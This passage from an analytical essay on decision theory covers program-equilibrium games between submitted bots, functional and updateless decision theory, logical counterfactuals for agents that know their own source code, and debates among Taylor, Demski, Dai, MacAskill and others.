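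The question arises again if a program can review its decision while it runs. The Stanford entry asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if ignoring it would benefit the player. It suggests that transparent players might do better with irrevocable "action protocols" than with intentions they can revise.

Suppose Ana adds a final step to CliqueBot. When the program finds a match and is about to cooperate, it checks whether defecting would earn more, given that Ben's program has already chosen. Defecting would earn 5 instead of 3, so it defects. The results depend on what Ben and his program can see.

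| Ana's program | Ben's program | Ana earns | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot reconsider | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Reconsiders, and the step is visible | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Reconsiders, but the step is hidden and Ben doesn't expect it | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Reconsiders, and the step is hidden but Ben expects it | Defects | 1 | 1 |

If the extra reconsideration step is in Ana's file, Ben's CliqueBot defects because the texts don't match. FairBot would also defect, because it couldn't prove that Ana's program cooperates. The step therefore lowers Ana's payoff by 2, and she should leave it out.

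If Ana and Ben both add the step, their texts match again, but both programs reconsider and defect. The cost is smaller if the step runs only some of the time. Suppose it runs independently in each program with probability h. Each submitter then averages

3(1 − h)² + 5h(1 − h) + h² = 3 − h − h².

With h at 0.2, this is 2.76. Any other file would still earn at most 1, so the two files are an equilibrium. Their payoffs fall gradually from 3 to 1 as reconsideration becomes more likely.

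**Hidden reconsideration.** Suppose Ana's file looks like an ordinary CliqueBot, but her computer runs the extra step with probability h. Ben's program cooperates because the texts match, so Ana averages 3 + 2h and Ben averages 3(1 − h).

Cooperation can survive a fault that Ana can't control if Ben knows the fault's rate, h. Ben would earn at most 1 with any other file, so he should keep CliqueBot as long as h is below 2/3. When h is 0.2, Ana averages 3.4 and Ben averages 2.4.

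If Ana secretly controls h, she earns most by setting it to 1. Ben can work this out, so he submits DefectBot and both earn 1, as with any undetectable deviation. Ana would be better off if she could prove to Ben that she can't reconsider.

#### Reconsidering without defecting

Reconsideration led to defection here because the extra step held Ben's action fixed. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben submit identical files, and the step assumes that identical programs return the same action on the same input. It then compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Both programs can reconsider openly without giving up mutual cooperation. This wouldn't work if Ana's program were in Python and Ben's were in BASIC, unless the step had some other way to link their outputs. The effect of reconsideration therefore depends on whether the program holds the other program's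 output fixed when it supposes a different output of its own.

A submitter can also change what the program values. Suppose Ana's program adds a bonus b to its own payoff whenever it cooperates. To keep cooperating when it reconsiders against a cooperator, it needs

3 + b > 5,

so b has to be above 2. But any bonus above 1 also makes it cooperate with DefectBot, since 0 + b is then more than the 1 it would get by defecting. Ana should therefore give the bonus only when Ben's program cooperates too. Her program then cooperates by ordinary maximising, because it is no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma by its own payoffs. This makes the cooperation rational by the program's standards without any help from line 3, while Ana still collects the original 3.

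### Functional decision theory

The recent version of the dispute concerns decision theories. Yudkowsky began his 2010 defence of timeless decision theory by imagining people who can make irrevocable resolutions. In Newcomb's problem, even a causal decision theorist should make such a resolution to take one box before the predictor acts, since this causes the predictor to put in the million. Once the prediction is made, the same person would wish they could take both boxes. Yudkowsky also argued that a causal decision-maker who could modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless one in many problems of this kind.

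Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the theory further in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent that follows it asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best result. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box without having resolved to beforehand, and it has no reason to change its mind later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theory with its rivals largely by how well their followers do. In this problem, for example, the functional agent gets the million and the causal agent doesn't.

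Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), and William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), object that this comparison may show which kind of agent it is best to be, but not which act is rational for someone who faces the choice. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the same objection to Yudkowsky, using two characters, Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice, but she would like to have Irene's disposition when the predictor examines her and then take both boxes.

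MacAskill's main example resembles Parfit's bomb. You must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right-hand box, and you can see the bomb in the left-hand one. You will never face another predictor. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box, even though the bomb will burn you to death.

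The theory's defenders can point out that an agent who takes the left-hand box almost always finds it empty and saves $100. This policy is worth the risk for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶ ($100 times a trillion trillion), so they have a good reason to submit a program that takes the left-hand box. MacAskill can accept this and still deny that someone who sees the bomb in that box should take it.

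He and Schwarz are right that one conclusion doesn't follow from the other. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with a similar argument about theories of rationality. Gauthier had argued that the standard theory of self-interest implies that we should adopt his theory, because we would do better if we believed it. Kagan answered that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, since they conflict. If the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe are no evidence for Gauthier's. Similarly, causal decision theory doesn't refute itself by implying that people should become timeless decision-makers.

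But functional decision theory doesn't need line 3. It evaluates the act directly, by what would follow if the agent's function returned something else. In MacAskill's case, if your function returned "left", the predictor's simulation of you would almost certainly have returned "left" too, and there would be no bomb. On this view, taking the left-hand box is the better act, not merely the result of a good disposition. Critics find this hard to accept because the supposition removes a bomb that you can already see.

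Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore agree that which agent it is best to be and which act it is best to perform are separate questions. But they would then have to defend their answer about the act without relying on their agents' winnings, and they can't do that without the missing account of impossible suppositions.

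## When the chooser is itself a known program

Until now, Ana has been a person who could have sent a different file, so the program-choice question has not required supposing anything impossible. The question loses this advantage if Ana is also a program, because her choice of file is then the output of a computation. Other agents never submit a file at all, such as a robot that learns what code it runs on and might still want to know what would have happened if it had acted differently.

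### A robot that reads its own code

Taylor's 2020 essay begins with a robot that learns its source code is A. The robot believes it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later, it runs A on everything it had observed when it was deciding, and A returns X. The robot would still like to say that it could have taken Y. But if it had taken Y after the same observations, A would have returned Y, whereas A actually returns X.

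One reader thought this was no worse than any other hypothetical, because people often imagine things that didn't happen and avoid contradictions by keeping what they imagine separate from what they know. Taylor answered that the contradiction is within the imagined world. The robot supposes that A returns Y, but anyone can calculate that A returns X without looking at the actual world. A robot with little computing power might never do this calculation, but a more powerful one would, so better reasoners have more trouble with these imagined worlds.

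Soares and Fallenstein concluded that agents like this robot need a theory of impossible suppositions. Taylor thinks the contradictions are a strong obstacle to such a theory and offers two ways to do without one.

### Denying that there is an answer

Taylor calls the first alternative counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there are only the actions the robot took and the observations it made, and there is no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. While deciding, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so it can choose by proving material conditionals, much as Slepnev's agent does and with the same risk of spurious proofs.

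These conditionals can guide the robot only until it knows that A returns X. Taylor's main objection is that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. If Ana's program is still comparing its options but Ben's has already proved what Ana's will return, Ben's program can't use the conditionals that guide Ana's to judge her program's choice.

A reader replied that the two perspectives aren't equal, because the agent that knows more is more likely to be right. That agent is more likely to be right about what Ana's program will do, but its extra knowledge doesn't help anyone judge whether the program chose well, because for that agent every conditional about the other option has become true.

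Abram Demski, who also works on decision theory for artificial agents, suggested keeping the nonrealism and replacing material conditionals with conditional probabilities. The agent would have to treat these as basic instead of calculating them from other probabilities in the usual way, so that it could hold a sensible belief about Y even after ruling Y out.

### Different behaviour, different code

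Taylor came to prefer the second alternative, policy-dependent source code. It keeps facts about what would have happened, but changes what the robot supposes.

1. Code A computes exactly one policy, and that policy takes X on learning "my code is A".
2. A robot that would take Y on learning "my code is A" has a different policy, so its code must be something else, such as B.
3. A robot running B would learn that its code is B. What it then does depends on how its policy responds to *that*.

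So the robot never has to imagine that it saw A and took Y. Taylor considers the original puzzle a mistake because it changes the robot's action without changing the code the robot would have found.

Oddly, the robot's response to "my code is A" therefore helps determine which code it has, even though a robot with the other response would never see that message. What the robot observes depends partly on what it would do later, including in situations it never reaches, whereas we normally assume that an agent's observations depend only on what it has already done. A reader compared this with Newcomb's problem: learning that your code is A is much like learning that the predictor expects you to do whatever A returns. Taylor agreed. A robot considering a different policy has to imagine finding different code, just as someone considering taking both boxes has to imagine a different prediction.

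The argument assumes that the robot reads its code correctly. Another reader pointed out that something might interfere with what it sees. A robot running B could read "A" on a faulty display and take Y without contradiction.

Taylor's proposal also offers a way to avoid spurious proofs. To prove that it will take X, the robot has to show that A returns X. But it believes that if it took Y, it wouldn't be running A, so the proof doesn't apply to that case. The robot can therefore still evaluate Y without a chicken rule.

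### How far back does the change go?

Demski asked why supposing that the robot had different code was any better than keeping its code and supposing that it ran differently. If the programmers wrote A, supposing that the code was B contradicts the process that led them to write A, just as supposing a different output contradicts how A runs.

Taylor accepted that the change implies a different past. A robot that found code B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, and that something had led them to do so. The difference eventually traces back to something that could have been otherwise, such as the initial conditions of the universe, a random event, or possibly the laws of physics. None of these requires a false statement about what a program returns. Taylor admitted that the theory wasn't worked out, but expected it to avoid logical contradictions.

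Demski then objected that a world with a different past might differ in ways that have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a left path, which always pays 10, and a right path, which pays 5. It has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to consider worlds where a robot with the same experience goes right anyway. Such robots might exist mainly in worlds where the right path usually pays 100. The robot would then go right, expecting a high payoff, and earn 5.

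Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have a similar problem. They ask us to suppose that a program which always picks the best option, faced with an obviously best option, returns the other one. If we hear that a robot went right, there are three possible explanations:

- going right was the best way to get what it wanted
- it wanted something else
- it wasn't trying to get the most of anything

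If we hold the code fixed, we are committed to the first, which Taylor finds the hardest to imagine. A robot that intends to go right on its hundredth turn should instead expect to find that it isn't a pure optimiser.

Demski replied with a more detailed example involving robots that go left unless a built-in rule applies. One robot's rule is that, after at least 10 turns, it goes right whenever it has gone right on no more than a tenth of its turns so far. The worlds that produce such robots might vary widely, and a few might be very rich. If this robot lives in a rich world, an ordinary robot will want to act the same way, because acting differently would prove that it isn't the robot in the rich world. The ordinary robot therefore goes right about one time in ten, forever, and averages 9.5 per turn instead of 10. Demski conceded that this was a loose guess about how such an agent would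 reason.

Taylor compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Not smoking is evidence that you lack the gene, but it doesn't protect you from cancer. Taylor expected policy-dependent source code to resemble evidential decision theory, in which you judge an act by what it is evidence for. Demski found the proposal more plausible by the end of the exchange, but still thought it would fail as in the example.

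Taylor is probably right that the fixed optimiser is the stranger supposition. Demski's worry, though, is about payoffs, and a strange supposition can still get those right. When Ana was unsure what Ben had submitted, she used the same probabilities for his file whichever of her own she was considering. Demski's robot changes its probabilities with the option. Suppose it thinks that 10% of robots that go right live in worlds where the right path pays 100, and that the rest earn 5. Going right then seems to be worth

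0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5,

which is more than 10. If its experience puts the chance of being in such a world at 1%, and it uses that figure for both options, going right is worth only 5.95.

Benja Fallenstein described a related mistake. The world is equally likely to be in good shape or in ruins. A predictor hands you a button if the world is in good shape and you are going to press it, or if the world is in ruins and you aren't. Pressing it harms you and does nothing else. Your choice affects only which of these worlds you receive the button in, so if you compare the two policies using the probabilities you had before you saw the button, pressing just harms you. The mistake is to take having the button as given, which makes pressing seem to guarantee that the world is in good shape.

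Taylor's robot would avoid that mistake, because Taylor intends it to choose a whole policy without updating on what it observes. Choosing that way doesn't help in Demski's example, because the robot's initial beliefs already link going right with being rich.

The robot could suppose that only its own code is different, as in the smallest-edit proposal. The paths would then have the correct values, 10 and 5. But its programmers would still have written A, which was Demski's first objection. If they are people, this is only physically odd, since someone could have altered the file after they finished. But if the programmer is itself a known program that returns A, supposing that it returned B is another logical counterfactual.

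### When the submitter is a program

Let S be a deterministic program that receives a description of the game, G, and returns the file that Ana submits. In fact,

S(G) = p.

Ana asked what would have happened if she had submitted p′. If Ana is the program S, she is asking what would have happened if S(G) had been p′. This is the same fixed-output question as before, except that the output is a file instead of an action.

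Moving from the program to the submitter therefore replaces an impossible supposition with a possible one only if the submitter isn't a known deterministic program. Supposing a different submitter, S′, doesn't help if another program, T, chose S, because "T chose S′" is also a false statement about a computation. The regress ends at a chooser whose code nobody knows, a random event, or the initial conditions that Taylor mentions. It also ends if we replace an output and ignore what produced it.

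Dai faced the same problem in *Towards a New Decision Theory* when he asked what an AI with access to its own source code, S, should output. He pointed out that "Run S" doesn't answer the question, because the question is what S should be.

The regress is harmless if Ben's program reads only the file Ana submits, and neither Ben's choice nor anything else in the game depends on how S reasons. Ana's payoff with any file f is then U₁(f, q), where q is Ben's actual file. We can calculate U₁(DefectBot, q) without supposing anything about S, because Ana earns the same whether DefectBot was submitted because S returned it, because Ana was a different program, or because someone swapped the files on the way to the tournament.

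S can do this calculation too. It should compute U₁ for each file and return the file with the highest payoff. If it instead searches for proofs of conditionals about its own output, it can find spurious ones even in this simple setting.

The result changes if Ben's program also reads S. Suppose Ben's program cooperates only if Ana's file cooperates with it and S would also have submitted a cooperating file against someone known to have submitted CooperateBot. If Ana had submitted CooperateBot, she would have earned 3 or 0, depending on what S does in that other game. Her file alone no longer determines her payoff, so we also need to know whether and how S would have differed.

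The regress also makes little practical difference when nobody knows the submitter's code. Taylor said that without determinism and known code, there is no obvious reason to consider impossible worlds. If Ana is a person, her choice may still result from a deterministic process, but nobody can derive a contradiction from supposing she chose differently.

### Identical submitters

The regress does matter if Ben's choice is linked to Ana's. Suppose S chooses the files for both of them, in separate rooms and with the same input, and can return only CooperateBot or DefectBot. Both programs ignore what they read, so it makes no difference whether they can read each other.

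If Ana holds Ben's file fixed, the dominance argument favours DefectBot. If the two choices move together, CooperateBot is better, because it earns 3 and DefectBot earns 1. This is the same problem as the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, except that the players are choosing programs instead of moves.

Suppose S actually returns CooperateBot, so Ana earns 3. The table shows what she would have earned under several ways of supposing that she submitted DefectBot instead.

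| What Ana supposes | Ben's file | Ana earns |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swapped her file on the way | CooperateBot | 5 |
| S returned DefectBot | DefectBot | 1 |
| Her code was different, and one programmer had copied it for both players | DefectBot | 1 |
| Her code was different, and two programmers had written the players' code independently | CooperateBot | 5 |

The last two rows apply Taylor's proposal. If Ana's code had been different, something in its history would have been different. Whether that also changes Ben's code depends on how the two came to match. But if the output of S itself changes, Ben's file changes too, even if the match is a coincidence.

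Dai raised a version of this problem in the discussion of his 2009 post. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. Each designer gets their AI's score. Dai thought that people in this position would defect, so they should build AIs that defect, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise sound decision procedure. To avoid the exception, he considered an AI that does what its designer would have wanted, given time to write down the best response to every possible input. This approach, which another commenter called "pass the buck" decision theory, hands the AI's decision back to its designer.

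One reply was that Dai had contradicted himself by applying the same reasoning to every designer while treating their decisions as independent. The decisions are *physically* independent, but if the problem has one correct answer and both designers are good at finding it, their choices are linked.

Dai answered with the example of a designer whose brain injury makes him build a defecting AI without noticing, but doesn't otherwise affect his skill. If everyone else's AI cooperates, his takes all their money, which Dai thought was absurd if cooperating was supposed to be the winning choice. A commenter replied that the man just got lucky. The injury works like the swapped file in the table, since it changes one player's submission without changing the reasoning that the players share. A designer who decided to defect on purpose would be changing that reasoning. Dai later allowed that two human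 players might cooperate, though he still thought it unlikely.

For people who merely think alike, the strength of the link matters. Let c be the probability that Ben submits CooperateBot if Ana does, and d the probability that he does so if she submits DefectBot. CooperateBot is better for her when

3c > 1 + 4d.

If c and d are equal, this never holds. If c is 1, it holds when d is below 1/2. The formula doesn't specify which facts Ana should hold fixed when she estimates c and d, and Dai and his critics disagreed about this.

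#### Files that can read each other

The conflict is smaller if S can also submit CliqueBot. CliqueBots can defect against each other when their wording differs, but two identical submitters produce identical text.

| Both submit | Each earns | Best other file if Ben's stays the same | Best other file if Ben's changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 3 |

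If Ana and Ben both submit CliqueBot, Ana can't gain by switching, whether Ben's file stays the same or changes with hers. If both submit DefectBot, she can gain only if Ben's choice changes with hers. Linked choices therefore rule out this bad equilibrium, which the program-choice question can't do when the two submit independently. Linked choices don't favour CliqueBot over CooperateBot, because two copies of either program earn each player 3.

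#### Submitters with different inputs

Two copies of S may receive different inputs. For example, one may be told that it is player 1 and the other that it is player 2. Then S(G, 1) and S(G, 2) are separate outputs, and supposing that the first is DefectBot doesn't determine the second.

S could instead choose a complete policy, with one file for each label. Before it knows which player it will be, its average payoff is 3 if both files are CooperateBot, 1 if both are DefectBot, and 2.5 if they differ, so it should choose CooperateBot for both. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two separate insights, and this case shows why an agent might need both. Choosing a policy lets S consider its two outputs together, but S still has only one policy, so to consider another it must suppose something impossible.

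#### Learning procedures as submitters

Machine learning provides a practical example of submitters that are programs. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, the researchers used the same training procedure to produce a neural network for each player. The networks played a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player received −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. Each network saw a noisy measure of how differently the two behaved.

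When the procedure improved the networks in turn, holding the other player's current network fixed, they generally ended up defecting, and averaged −5.26 over 26 runs. In a second experiment, the procedure first trained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random opponents, then improved them in turn as before. Of the 28 runs, 26 reached an equilibrium with partial cooperation, and the average over all 28 was −2.77.

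Training a network against its own copy changes both players' behaviour together, as supposing a different output from S does. But cooperation survived the later training because the networks could detect differences, so a network that defected did worse even if the other stayed fixed. The result shows that moving both players together can help a learning procedure find a good equilibrium, but not that Ana should reason this way when neither program can detect anything about the other.

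### Can an earlier choice settle the later one?

One can also answer the fixed-output question by asking which program the agent would have chosen to become. Fallenstein argued in 2010 that this is the correct justification for updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looks best before the agent has observed anything.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Dai's post models as a short program. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, so paying now costs you $100 and gets you nothing.

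The argument for paying goes back to the previous day:

1. If you had expected this game yesterday, you would have wanted to rewrite yourself as an agent that pays, because that agent gains $4,950 on average.
2. Rewriting yourself is an ordinary choice between programs, made before the predictor examines you.
3. An agent whose decision theory refuses to pay would therefore replace that theory if it could.
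4. A good decision theory shouldn't give its followers a reason to replace it, so it should recommend paying.

This would mean that Ana's program should return whatever she would have wanted it to return when she submitted it. The argument resembles the case for acting on rational dispositions, except that its test applies to a whole theory, which passes if an agent would keep it.

#### The earlier chooser's theory

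The new program depends on the theory the agent used to choose it. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls the result "Son of X", where X is the original theory. Son of X's commitments depend on which ones X endorsed at the time of the rewrite.

Suppose X is causal decision theory. An agent that rewrites itself today can affect only predictions made from today onwards, so its successor will take one box if the predictor examines it tomorrow, but both boxes if the predictor made its prediction last week. One commenter on Dai's post described such a successor as preferring $1,000 in any Newcomb's problem set before midnight on 15 October 2060, and behaving sensibly after that.

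The same dependence appears with identical submitters. If Ana and Ben are copies of a causal agent, and their successors can't read each other, each copy holds the other's successor fixed and builds one that defects, so both earn 1. Copies that treat their choices as linked build successors that cooperate, and both earn 3. Asking which program they would choose to become therefore repeats the disagreement about identical submitters. Dai described an AI that does what its creator would have wanted, and made a related observation about the case where the creator is a causal agent. If nobody can tell this AI from a timeless AI, it does at least as well as a timeless AI in the same world, but a world full of such AIs does worse than a world full of timeless ones.

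#### Decisions nobody could have prepared for

Sometimes there was never a good time to rewrite yourself. Suppose the predictor tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple if the coin had landed tails. You have always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so you would never have gained by becoming an agent that pays. In 2010, Fallenstein concluded that you shouldn't pay in this case.

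Fallenstein later gave up that restriction. If the coin had landed tails, nobody with your memories would exist, but the predictor could still have worked out what someone with your memories would do and acted on it. Your decision procedure affects what happens in both cases, even if nobody runs it in one of them. This gives you a reason to pay even without an earlier choice of program. But this reasoning again relies on the output of a computation and everything that depends on it, which the argument from self-modification was meant to explain.

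#### Who gains from the earlier point of view?

*Two Types of Updatelessness* separates cases by who benefits. In the first type, an agent does better in its present situation by reasoning as its earlier self would have. In the second, which includes counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to other possible versions of the agent, and the one who has to pay no longer believes they exist. Identical submitters are closer to the first type, because if Ana's and Ben's choices are linked, Ana herself earns 3 instead of 1.

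In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni objects to judging the later agent by the earlier one's interests. In Newcomb's problem, your earlier self wins if the predictor expects you to take one box, but your later self faces boxes that are already full or empty and doesn't win by taking only one. DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to define winning from any perspective but the deciding agent's. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* responds to this kind of discomfort by treating the recommendations as a way of cooperating with your past self, which is a reason from outside decision theory.

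DiGiovanni also considers the reply that rational people follow through on their intentions. Usually, nothing relevant has changed since they formed the intention, so there is no conflict. In other cases, the earlier intention already determines what they do, so nothing is left to decide. CliqueBot is an example of the second case. A program that compares its options while running is harder to classify, because its code determines the result only through that comparison.

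#### Betting on digits of pi

In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, Demski, writing as abramdemski (2015), proposed that the right account of impossible suppositions is the one an agent would give itself through self-modification if it lacked one.

Suppose Sandy bets with a predictor on whether a distant digit of pi is even. Neither knows the digit. Sandy will win $120 if it is even and owe $100 if it is odd, so the bet is worth $10 to Sandy on average. The predictor can't force Sandy to pay, so it offers the bet only if it predicts that Sandy would pay after losing.

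They calculate the digit, and it is odd. An even digit is logically impossible, so if Sandy now reconsiders the policy of paying, it seems to cost $100 for no benefit, and Sandy refuses. The predictor foresees this and never offers the bet. An agent that could rewrite itself would therefore want to keep giving weight to the impossible case in which the digit was even.

Demski suggests treating mathematical discoveries like observations. The agent would start with rough probabilities for mathematical facts and choose in advance how to respond to each discovery, including ones it could never actually make. It would learn more mathematics but keep using the original probabilities to evaluate its policy. More recently, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski has formally studied, for several versions of updateless decision theory, which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself.

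The 2015 essay raises a serious objection to its own argument. The predictor decides whether to offer the bet by working out what Sandy *would* do after losing, so it already has some account of counterfactuals. It may be forcing that account on Sandy, and a predictor with a different account might make Sandy adopt a different one. Demski answers that any agent that revises its probabilities for mathematical facts, and then uses the revised probabilities to change its policy, will make inconsistent decisions over time. That is a reason to keep one set of probabilities, but it doesn't determine which set to keep.

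In a program game, Ben's program can do what the predictor does. Suppose it reads Ana's code and cooperates only if her program holds his action fixed when considering a different output. Ana would then rewrite her program to reason that way, and it would defect and earn 5. If Ben's program cooperated only with programs that treat his action as depending on their output, she would rewrite hers to do that, and earn 3 if it cooperated. Ben has little reason to submit the first program, so Ana could reasonably ignore it, as she could TrollBot.
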